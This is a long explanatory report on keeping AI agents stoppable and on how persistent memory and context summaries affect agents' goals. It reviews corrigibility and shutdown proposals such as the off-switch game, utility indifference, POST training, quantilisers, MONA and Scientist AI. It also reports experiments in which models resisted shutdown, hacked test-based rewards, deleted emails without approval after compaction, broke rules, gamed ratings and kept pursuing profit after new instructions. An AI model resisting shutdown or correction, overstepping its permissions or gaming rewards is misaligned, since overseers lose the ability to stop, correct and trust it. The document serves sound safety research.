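When a guardrail is absent or fails to catch an unsafe plan, or when a penalty is too small, the planner uses unauthorised means to do its assigned task, such as booking the trip or carrying the tray. It takes the forbidden step only because the step helps with that task. The other errors can give the planner a proxy goal, such as winning praise, keeping the tray level or producing a convincing camera image.

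None of them turns an explicit objective into a different one, so LeCun is right that a planner has no obvious route from "tidy the mailbox" to a final goal that nobody assigned. The most likely exception is the critic. It can persist from task to task, nobody writes down what it has learned, and the planner tries to lower the critic's estimates just as it tries to lower the intrinsic cost. If losing access to an account had usually come before a failed booking over hundreds of trips, the critic might give a high cost to any state in which the agent has lost access, even when the task is only to tidy a mailbox. The planner would then have a reason to delete the airline's security warning, although access is not part of its written objective.

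If a critic kept across tasks consistently misjudged the intrinsic costs, the planner could have something close to a lasting goal of its own. This is an inference from the design, and none of the experiments described here tested for it. Engineers could look for the problem by comparing the critic's estimates with the intrinsic costs that followed. They could also prevent it by training a new critic for each kind of task, but the planner would lose some of what it had learned. They can't make the same comparison for an agent that learned its goal entirely from rewards, because it has no separate written objective to check against.

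## Can a planner be made to accept being stopped?

A mistaken objective does limited harm if people can stop the planner and correct it. But a planner with a long enough job has a reason to prevent that, as the coffee robot does. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models and found none that complied with shutdown in every scenario. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a planner's reason to resist while keeping its ability to plan far ahead.

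*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps people's attempts to change it or switch it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and ensure that any agents it builds are corrigible too. An agent that always stopped on command but hid whatever might prompt the command would not qualify.

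Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that had no reason to resist being stopped. They thought it a mistake to build an agent with such a reason and then add penalties for resisting, because the agent would search for kinds of resistance that the penalties didn't cover.

### Asking when unsure

In the off-switch game, the agent's goal is to do what a person values, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

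Suppose the trip agent could cancel the traveller's Monday dinner so that she can catch an earlier flight. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20, because the dinner may be with an important client. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent asks first, she will approve in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than acting at once.

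Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for this gain when the person always chooses correctly:

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

U is the action's value to the person. Asking is better than switching off by the first quantity, here 7, and better than acting at once by the second, here 6. The gain from asking over the best alternative is the smaller of the two, which can't be negative. A press here is evidence that the action was a mistake, unlike the random presses in the coffee example.

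Real people make mistakes too. The table shows what the agent gains by asking a person instead of acting at once. An error means that the person refuses a good action or approves a bad one.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Gain if she never errs | Gain if she errs 10% of the time | Gain if she errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
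| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | −0.81 | −2.83 |

A negative number means the agent does better by acting without her. If she errs one time in ten, the agent stops asking once it is about 95 per cent sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a milder model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Sometimes the agent is right not to defer, and they give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

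LeCun's planner is an extreme case, because it treats its written cost as final. When someone presses its switch, it learns nothing about whether the cost is right, so in the off-switch game it has no reason to allow the press. Engineers could make a planner unsure of its objective, but the doubt has to match the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with too much doubt becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. Their model also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the trip agent could learn about the dinner by reading the traveller's mail, it might disable the switch, read the mail and then decide for itself.

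The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an agent has code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, with equal probability. Only the agent knows which version the code works on, and only the user knows which version she is running.

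| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user should refuse on the old version and approve on the new one, which gives an average of 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user, even though the agent's only goal is to help her. If the agent could report which kind of code it had, she would approve only compatible code, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But if it can pass on only some of this, the best policy may involve less deference than if it could not communicate at all.

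A more basic difficulty is that the approach requires the agent to have the goal of serving the person already. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what that involves. The agent has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty about the details does not lead it to doubt the mistaken instruction. For this reason, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the approach seems to require solving the alignment problem first.

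Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. He compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat the revolting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, because the request suggests danger and because the agent gives some weight to what people want. Thorstad argues that even an imperfectly aligned agent could heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. That is plausible, but people also need to be able to stop an agent when only a hotel booking is at stake, and a modest concern for their wishes may not be enough to ensure this.

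### Making shutdown worth the same

Utility indifference can be applied even to an agent that is certain of its goal. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person who keeps a finger on a detonator while watching an AI. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues try to make an agent accept being stopped by giving it two utility functions. The agent maximises its normal one if nobody presses the off switch, and one that rewards shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how large to make the reward for shutting down.

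Suppose a robot's expected score is 10 if nobody presses its off switch, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. The robot can hide its mistakes, which cuts that chance to 10 per cent, or misbehave, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action lowers its expected score without a press from 10 to 9. If somebody presses the switch, the robot's score is only the reward for shutting down.

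| Reward for shutting down | Score if it does neither | Score if it hides mistakes | Score if it misbehaves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Hide mistakes |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Do neither |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Misbehave |

With these numbers, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 removes the robot's reason to hide mistakes and its reason to misbehave. If hiding mistakes and misbehaving had no downside for the robot, only a reward of exactly 10 would remove both reasons. The right reward also changes with the robot's prospects, so Armstrong's method uses a correcting term that keeps the two values equal.

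An indifferent agent has no reason to interfere with its switch or to maintain it. If the wire to the switch came loose, the agent would make no effort to fix it. In Thornley and colleagues' summary, such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no incentive to stay able to shut down safely. It therefore lacks the tendency to repair safety measures, which corrigibility requires. Somebody must also define a safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues call a difficult problem in its own right. An agent that stops halfway through a payment, or leaves a copy running elsewhere, hasn't shut down safely.

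The method suits a planner with an explicit objective because engineers can add the correcting term to the code, but a language-model agent has no obvious place for it. Later theoretical work has looked for designs that meet more of the requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that one design can be both corrigible and beneficial overall, assuming people are reasonably vigilant.

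### No preference about how long it runs

Developers could also train an agent never to resist shutdown. The draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its models in September 2026 includes a rule that they accept shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, expects developers to try this kind of training but doubts that it will always work, because the rule is complicated. For example, an agent would have to learn that avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resistance, but avoiding one by doing good work does not.

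Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He suggests training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer one ten-step life to another, but has no preference between any ten-step life and any twenty-step life, however good or bad either is. Preference is defined here only by behaviour, so the agent prefers one option if it always chooses it over the other, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

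This differs from ordinary indifference, where any small improvement to one option would make it the preferred one. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may be unable to decide between pistachio and mint, and still be unable to decide when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single score can't represent these preferences. Clark accepts that his argument about the drawbacks of a human veto doesn't apply to agents with preferences like these, because it assumes that a single number can represent how well the agent's goal is going.

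Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips, because he wants the method to work even when training has produced a bad goal. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of continuing to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 per cent chance of making two later. Resisting gives it 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown gives it 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists.

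A POST-agent compares the options separately for each length of life. In the shorter life, it makes one paperclip if it allows shutdown and none if it resists. In the longer life, it makes three if it allows shutdown and two if it resists. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property he calls Neutrality, under which the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length of life more likely than another.

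Thornley argues that an agent trained to choose randomly between run lengths would not resist shutdown at random, because in the real world either choice leaves some chance of every length. The agent is then choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths, and it can have firm preferences between those.

The agent can still plan ahead. In a fuller version of the theory, it adds up an option's value across the possible lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or, if it is still running at the next step, $3 then. Taking the dollar earns $1 at either length, a total of $2. Investing earns nothing at the shorter length and $3 at the longer, a total of $3, so the agent invests. But if it weights the two lengths equally, it will also invest when there is a 99 per cent chance that somebody stops it first, which gives the user an expected return of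 three cents instead of a certain dollar.

Thornley describes two cases in which a POST-agent might still resist shutdown. It might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient place, although installing several switches in different places would make this unlikely to matter. It might also treat a successful escape as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips, in which case allowing shutdown would no longer be better for every trajectory length. Thornley expects the agent to put little effort into such an attempt, since escaping with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. He also acknowledges that the agent could build other agents that resist shutdown, though exact copies would share its neutrality.

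### Training for neutrality

To train POST-agents, Thornley and colleagues give an agent the same task many times and reduce its reward for repeating the same length. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the longer life in all of its first ten runs has its next reward multiplied by 0.59 if it does so again, and by 1.69 if it switches. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. The best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as that length allows.

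Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this on agents that move around grids of up to five squares by five, each containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. On new grids, the agents chose fairly randomly between shorter and longer runs. They also collected between 11 and 18 per cent more of the coins available for the length they chose than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that the randomness kept the agents from fitting too closely to the training grids.

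*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the project, reports results for two language models with about eight billion parameters each. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice questions, each with a good and a bad option for both a shorter and a longer life. They then gave the models 500 questions of a new kind, in which a model could make a longer life more likely by accepting a lower score for each length. Doing so always raised the expected score, so a maximiser would do it and a neutral agent would not.

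| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a longer life | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The second row is the most interesting because the training questions didn't involve giving something up to change the chance of shutdown. The models had learned to choose randomly between lengths, and they also became less willing to give something up to run for longer, as the theory predicts. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, far below 30 per cent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model chose to influence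 a human overseer 91 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after. All these models were answering short questions, and they were not tested on long tasks with real off switches.

Thorstad objects that there is no limit to how much a neutral agent can lose, because in the grids it chooses randomly between the shorter and longer lives however many coins the longer one offers. He compares it to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had considered a similar comparison and replied that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers the outcome that paying makes more likely. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail, but a neutral agent has no preference between lives of different lengths.

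That answers the objection that neutrality is irrational, but not the objection that it is wasteful. A neutral coffee robot on a 500-step job wouldn't spend even one step asking passers-by not to switch it off by accident, although its owner would want it to. How much this matters depends on how often people stop agents by mistake.

### Aiming lower

Other proposals limit how hard a planner optimises. A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose the coffee robot has no penalty for disabling the switch and accepts any plan with at least a 75 per cent chance of success. On the 10-step errand, leaving the switch alone succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the robot doesn't need to disable it, but disabling it is also acceptable and the rule doesn't favour either plan. On the 100-step job, leaving the switch alone succeeds only 37 per cent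 of the time, so the robot must disable it to reach its target. Satisficing can therefore work only when the robot is likely to succeed without disabling the switch.

A shutdown timer instead limits the length of the job by making the agent prefer to shut down after a set period. Thornley and colleagues think this would help, but doubt that any period is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

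Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, proposed in 2016, limits the search itself. It starts from a source of fairly safe plans, such as those people would think of, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No plan is then more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it was in the source. In the earlier example, where ten unsafe plans got past the guardrail along with 8,000 safe ones, the planner always chose an unsafe one. A quantiliser that drew from the top tenth would choose an unsafe one only about once in 80 tries.

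The quantiliser gives up plans that the source rarely produces, however good they are, and its guarantee offers little protection if the source is unsafe. The guarantee also weakens if the agent repeats the process at every step, because each repetition can multiply in another factor of 1/q.

Some language-model systems already do something similar. If a model writes ten candidate plans and a second network picks the best, any given plan is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model wrote only one. That simple limit doesn't apply to a planner that refines its candidates over many rounds, as the V-JEPA 2 arm did.

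### Human approval of longer plans

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different restriction in 2025, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a success at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it is likely to be useful later. The overseer supplies the foresight, so training doesn't reward an agent for a long plan whose purpose only the agent could know.

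If the trip agent copies a password during one booking and the copy makes later bookings succeed more often, ordinary training over a series of trips could reinforce copying. Under MONA, those later successes wouldn't count, and copying would earn a reward only if the overseer approved of it at the time.

In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write tests that were easy to pass under ordinary training, but avoided this two-step reward hacking when trained with MONA. MONA can't stop a model from cheating within a single step or remove any ability to plan ahead that the model gained from earlier training. It also gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't recognise in advance, which may include some of those that would make a very capable planner most worth using.

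### Prediction without action

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change, a system that doesn't act. Their Scientist AI would form theories to explain its data and use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It resembles LeCun's world model without the actor or the cost module. It would have no task in the world for a shutdown to interrupt.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build this system, with $40 million from philanthropists. According to the November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* by Be Giant, Scientist AI is meant to have no goals or memory of its own. It will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It will estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

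Like the separate safety network in Mootz and colleagues' maze, such a predictor need not share the planner's blind spots. But an agent that searches widely may still find harmful actions that the predictor rates as safe. People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some result and having software carry out the answers. Whoever builds that software would have to solve the shutdown problem again.

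### What each proposal costs

| Proposal | What it gives up | What it assumes | Tried in language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Speed, because the agent waits for approval | The agent's goal is to serve a person who is usually right | Not directly |
| Utility indifference | Any reason to maintain the switch | Engineers can write the agent's utility function and calculate the correction | Not directly |
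| POST | Efforts to stay on that would help the user | Training on simple choices carries over to complex work | Yes, with multiple-choice questions |
| Satisficing | The best plans | Ordinary plans can reach the target | Mainly a theoretical proposal |
| Quantilisers | Good plans that the source rarely produces | The source of plans is fairly safe | In a related form, by picking the best of several answers |
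| MONA | Strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good | The overseer can judge each step | Yes, on simple tasks |
| Scientist AI | The ability to act | The predictor recognises harm and has no goals | In development |

Developers could combine several of these methods. For example, they could train a language-model agent with MONA, have it ask when it is unsure, and train it to be neutral about shutdown in case the other two fail.

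Persistent memory would make some of the proposals harder to use. An agent that remembers hundreds of the traveller's decisions may become 99 per cent sure of what she wants. If it also believes that she errs one time in ten, it loses 0.81 points by asking, whereas it used to gain 4.7. Memory causes a different problem for POST training, which relies on the agent not knowing which lengths it chose before. An agent with a record of its earlier runs could alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random, so developers would have to withhold that record during training.

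## What does persistent memory do to an agent's goals?

Besides making an agent harder to stop, memory can change what the agent pursues. An agent that keeps notes between jobs might hold on to its assigned goal longer, lose part of it, or pick up a goal that nobody assigned.

### How current agents remember

A language model keeps no record of what it has done. Each time the runtime calls it, the model reads the text in its context window and produces more text. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) call such models stateless and describe an agent's memory as "just another form of context". The trip agent remembers last spring's missed connection only if software puts a sentence about it back into the context window.

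A larger context window lets an agent recall more within a session, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the window's contents don't automatically carry over to the next session. A job lasting several hours may also produce more text than the window can hold. The models that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* have limits between 400,000 and about a million tokens. When the window fills, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

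Other kinds of memory outlast the session. Coding agents load instruction files when they start, and *Bad Memory* (2026) cites CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's Claude Code and AGENTS.md in OpenAI's Codex as examples. Some agents have a store of past episodes, and software searches it for entries that resemble the current task. Developers can also train a model on its own work, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text.

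| Kind of memory | What remains after the task | Who can read it | How people can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Nothing, unless the software saves it | Anyone with access to the logs | End the session and delete the logs |
| Summary of earlier work | Nothing, unless the software saves it | Anyone with access to the logs | Edit or delete the text |
| Notes and files | Everything in them | Anyone with access to the files, usually including the agent | Edit or delete the files |
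| Searchable store | Every entry, though the agent sees only what a search returns | Whoever runs the store | Delete entries, once someone has found the right ones |
| Weights | Whatever training changed, in every later task | Nobody can reliably read individual memories | Go back to an earlier copy of the model |

### Two opposed predictions

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) expects a record of an agent's past actions to help people monitor, understand and control it, but also to create significant new risks.

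The travel agent that copied a password during one booking and deleted a security warning a week later shows why memory could be dangerous. The same weights run in both sessions, so they could give the agent a standing tendency to keep its access. But a note can also record that the agent has copied a password and where it put the copy, which the weights can't do unless training changes them between sessions. Memory therefore matters more for carrying out a plan over several sessions than for having an unassigned aim.

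A note that an agent needs to continue its plan is also evidence of that plan, left somewhere people might look. Memory can help keep the assigned goal in view too, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, argues that explicit stored goals reduce drift. But more memory doesn't automatically improve oversight. *Springdrift* (2026) warns that adding memory to an agent built for single sessions gives "recall without accountability", because people may still be unable to reconstruct why the agent made a decision.

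### Goal drift over a long run

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund over more than 100,000 tokens. An agent managed the fund's shares, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it directly to switch.

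The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that an agent puts into suitable companies falls below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, running each version of the task 20 times. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

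The messages that worked best on these agents appealed to helpfulness, for example by saying that a change of strategy would help pension funds. An agent trained to be helpful may have been responding to what people seemed to want, without having forgotten anything.

Another version of the experiment tested whether an instrumental goal could turn into a final one. The agent had to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, though in the hardest version it was slightly slow to sell the ones it had bought for profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

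To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random sentences. The more random sentences the agent had in its history, the worse it did afterwards. This suggests that agents drift because they imitate their own history, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

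*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading task with newer models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit. The researchers then gave the models the history of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

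In a harder test, the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had spent 32 quarters pursuing a temporary goal and another ten failing to return fully to the real one. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to prioritize by medical need. In the version of that test without a temporary goal, every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after being given a history of drift.

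In one test of correction, after an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. These agents behaved like Omohundro's chess robot, which resists a change of goal. The simpler explanation is that they followed the pattern in their history, but the attempt to change their goal fails either way.

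These experiments took place within a single context, so they tested long histories rather than memory across sessions. But a memory system that loads old transcripts into a new task would put an agent in much the same position as the models that took over from GPT-4o mini.

### What summaries leave out

Each summary can omit part of the assignment. Salle and colleagues studied coding agents that had to rebuild an existing program. The first message gave the goal and three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing summaries included a request to keep constraints.

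If each summary had a 31 per cent chance of losing each remaining rule, about 2.9 rules would be missing after ten summaries. Rules are actually lost more slowly, probably because models differ so much. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

The agents rarely lost the goal, and they could recover their progress by rereading their files. Summarising more often barely changed task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a developer who looked only at the scores would miss the problem. An agent that remembers the goal but not the rules may use unauthorised means without any sign that they are unauthorised.

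In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised. Afterwards, a user told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

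*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Agents never broke a rule when they could see it in full, but after their history was summarised once, they broke it 30 per cent of the time overall. The rate was 0 for GLM-5.1 and 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made them more likely to lose the rule.

Violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. Models learn the general norms in training, but limits like the $100 one or the traveller's $1,200 budget exist only in the context.

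Chen also had some models work from summaries that other models had written. GLM broke the organisation's rules 7 per cent of the time with its own summaries and 53 per cent of the time with DeepSeek's, so whether it followed the rules depended largely on what the summary contained.

Forgetting doesn't explain all rule-breaking. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agents that cheated began before the first summary. The researchers suggest that breaking a rule may sometimes lead to forgetting it, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

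Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of the instructions they added to long conversations remained after compaction, while Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent remained in 44 real coding sessions. The two tests measured different things. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted a single instruction into about 100,000 tokens of other material. In the real sessions, many instructions described the product, and summaries lost only 6 per cent of those, compared with 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

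### When agents learn from their own past

Stored experience can change an agent's behaviour by adding to what it knows. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent save strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent before. Its weights hadn't changed, and nobody had planted anything harmful in its memory.

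In another experiment, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings, which had become a proxy goal for good service.

The researchers also wrote histories in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback, and gave them to seven models. In one case, a medical agent whose history rewarded reassuring patients told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. With these histories, the models behaved unsafely 71.8 per cent of the time on average, whereas they never did so without memory. Telling them to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced this to 51.4 per cent. These rates show how strongly a misleading history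 can affect an agent, but not how often agents build up such histories on their own.

Accurate memories can also make an agent's actions worse. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of eight models, remembered preferences affected actions to which they didn't apply. For example, an agent that remembers that a traveller likes cheap flights might choose inadequate medical insurance for her. Such memories made between 38 and 83 per cent of actions worse, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to bring out this failure, so everyday rates are probably lower.

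These changes can be hard to reverse. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it collect 50 memories, and then restored the original description. Its answers remained almost as far from the original ones as they had been before the restoration. The paper suggests that the memories preserved the change, but the researchers had not yet tested this by clearing them.

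The effects of training an agent on its own work are even harder to undo. Shao and colleagues found that models gradually became less safe as they trained on problems they had written, even when the problems contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

### Using memory to keep agents on task

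The simplest way to avoid losing rules is to store them outside the summary. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract standing instructions and add them back after each compaction, preserving over 90 per cent of them. Chen's version used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero.

An agent doesn't always follow a rule that is in its context. After compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, but the email agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent has the current information but acts on an older version. If the traveller lowers her budget to $900, for instance, the agent might still book a $1,100 flight.

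In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second model that decides when the acting agent needs a reminder. This memory agent monitors the recent steps, keeps a list of requirements, facts and failed attempts, and either sends a short reminder or sends nothing.

| Acting agent | Test | Success without reminders | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Command-line tasks | 37.6% | 45.9% |
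| Claude Opus 4.6 | Command-line tasks | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Customer service | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Customer service | 66.2% | 68.7% |

In one case, an airline customer claimed to have gold status, but the records showed an ordinary member. The agent without reminders paid compensation based on the claim, while the agent with reminders received one telling it to rely on the records. Showing the agent the whole list at every step helped less on average than selective reminders. Overall success measures obedience only indirectly, though, because an agent can also fail by getting a command wrong.

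### Are the goals stable enough to matter?

Perrier and Bennett offer a more basic reason to doubt that memory gives agents lasting goals. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change of wording can alter a plan. They argue that language-model agents therefore lack the continuity and consistency people expect of normal agents, and that adding memory reduces these problems without removing them. If they are right, the instrumental convergence argument is hard to apply to such agents, because an agent has little reason to protect itself for the sake of a goal it may not have next month.

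This is a good objection to assuming that every agent has one hidden goal behind all its behaviour. But the system can keep state between calls even if the model doesn't. For example, a file that lists the next steps of a plan can direct a new session. Perrier and Bennett rightly reply that the model may depart from the file, but how often it does so is an empirical question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to the right purchases in all 240 runs, and the newer models resisted 30 quarters of pressure. Goals also need to be stable only for as long as the plan takes, which may be an afternoon.

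An agent whose goals shift easily may be bad at carrying out a secret plan, but it is also bad at keeping to its assigned task, so instability isn't a safeguard either. But agents that resist drift may be harder to correct, as Menon and colleagues point out.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* gives a different reason for optimism. If the software around the model handles memory and permissions, developers can record what the agent stores and limit what it can do without understanding the model's weights. An agent whose weights stay fixed would have to store any new plan in text that people could inspect or delete.

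That is an advantage, but reading the notes doesn't always reveal how they will affect the agent's behaviour. An entry saying that a customer received a refund and gave five stars looks harmless, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that a group of slightly biased memories may change behaviour long before any single entry triggers a safety check. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also predicts that the advantage will shrink. As developers train agents on long tasks, the models learn what to store and when to stop, and those habits are then stored in the weights. LeCun's planner has a similar weakness, because its critic learns from stored experience.

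### Has memory given an agent a goal of its own?

The best-supported effect of memory is that agents lose the limits placed on them. Three groups found this with different models and tasks, and one also found it in real users' sessions. There is also good evidence that memory can create proxy goals, though much of it comes from histories that researchers wrote for the purpose. Memory can also preserve the assigned goal, but the systems that did this stored rules separately or used a second model to give reminders.

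None of these experiments found an agent that had formed its own goal and carried it from task to task. The refund agent comes closest, but it had ratings to gain, and nobody knows whether it would have continued without them. The models that kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed were continuing a goal that people had given them. These results are only weak evidence that memory can't lead agents to form their own lasting goals, because the experiments weren't designed to look for them.

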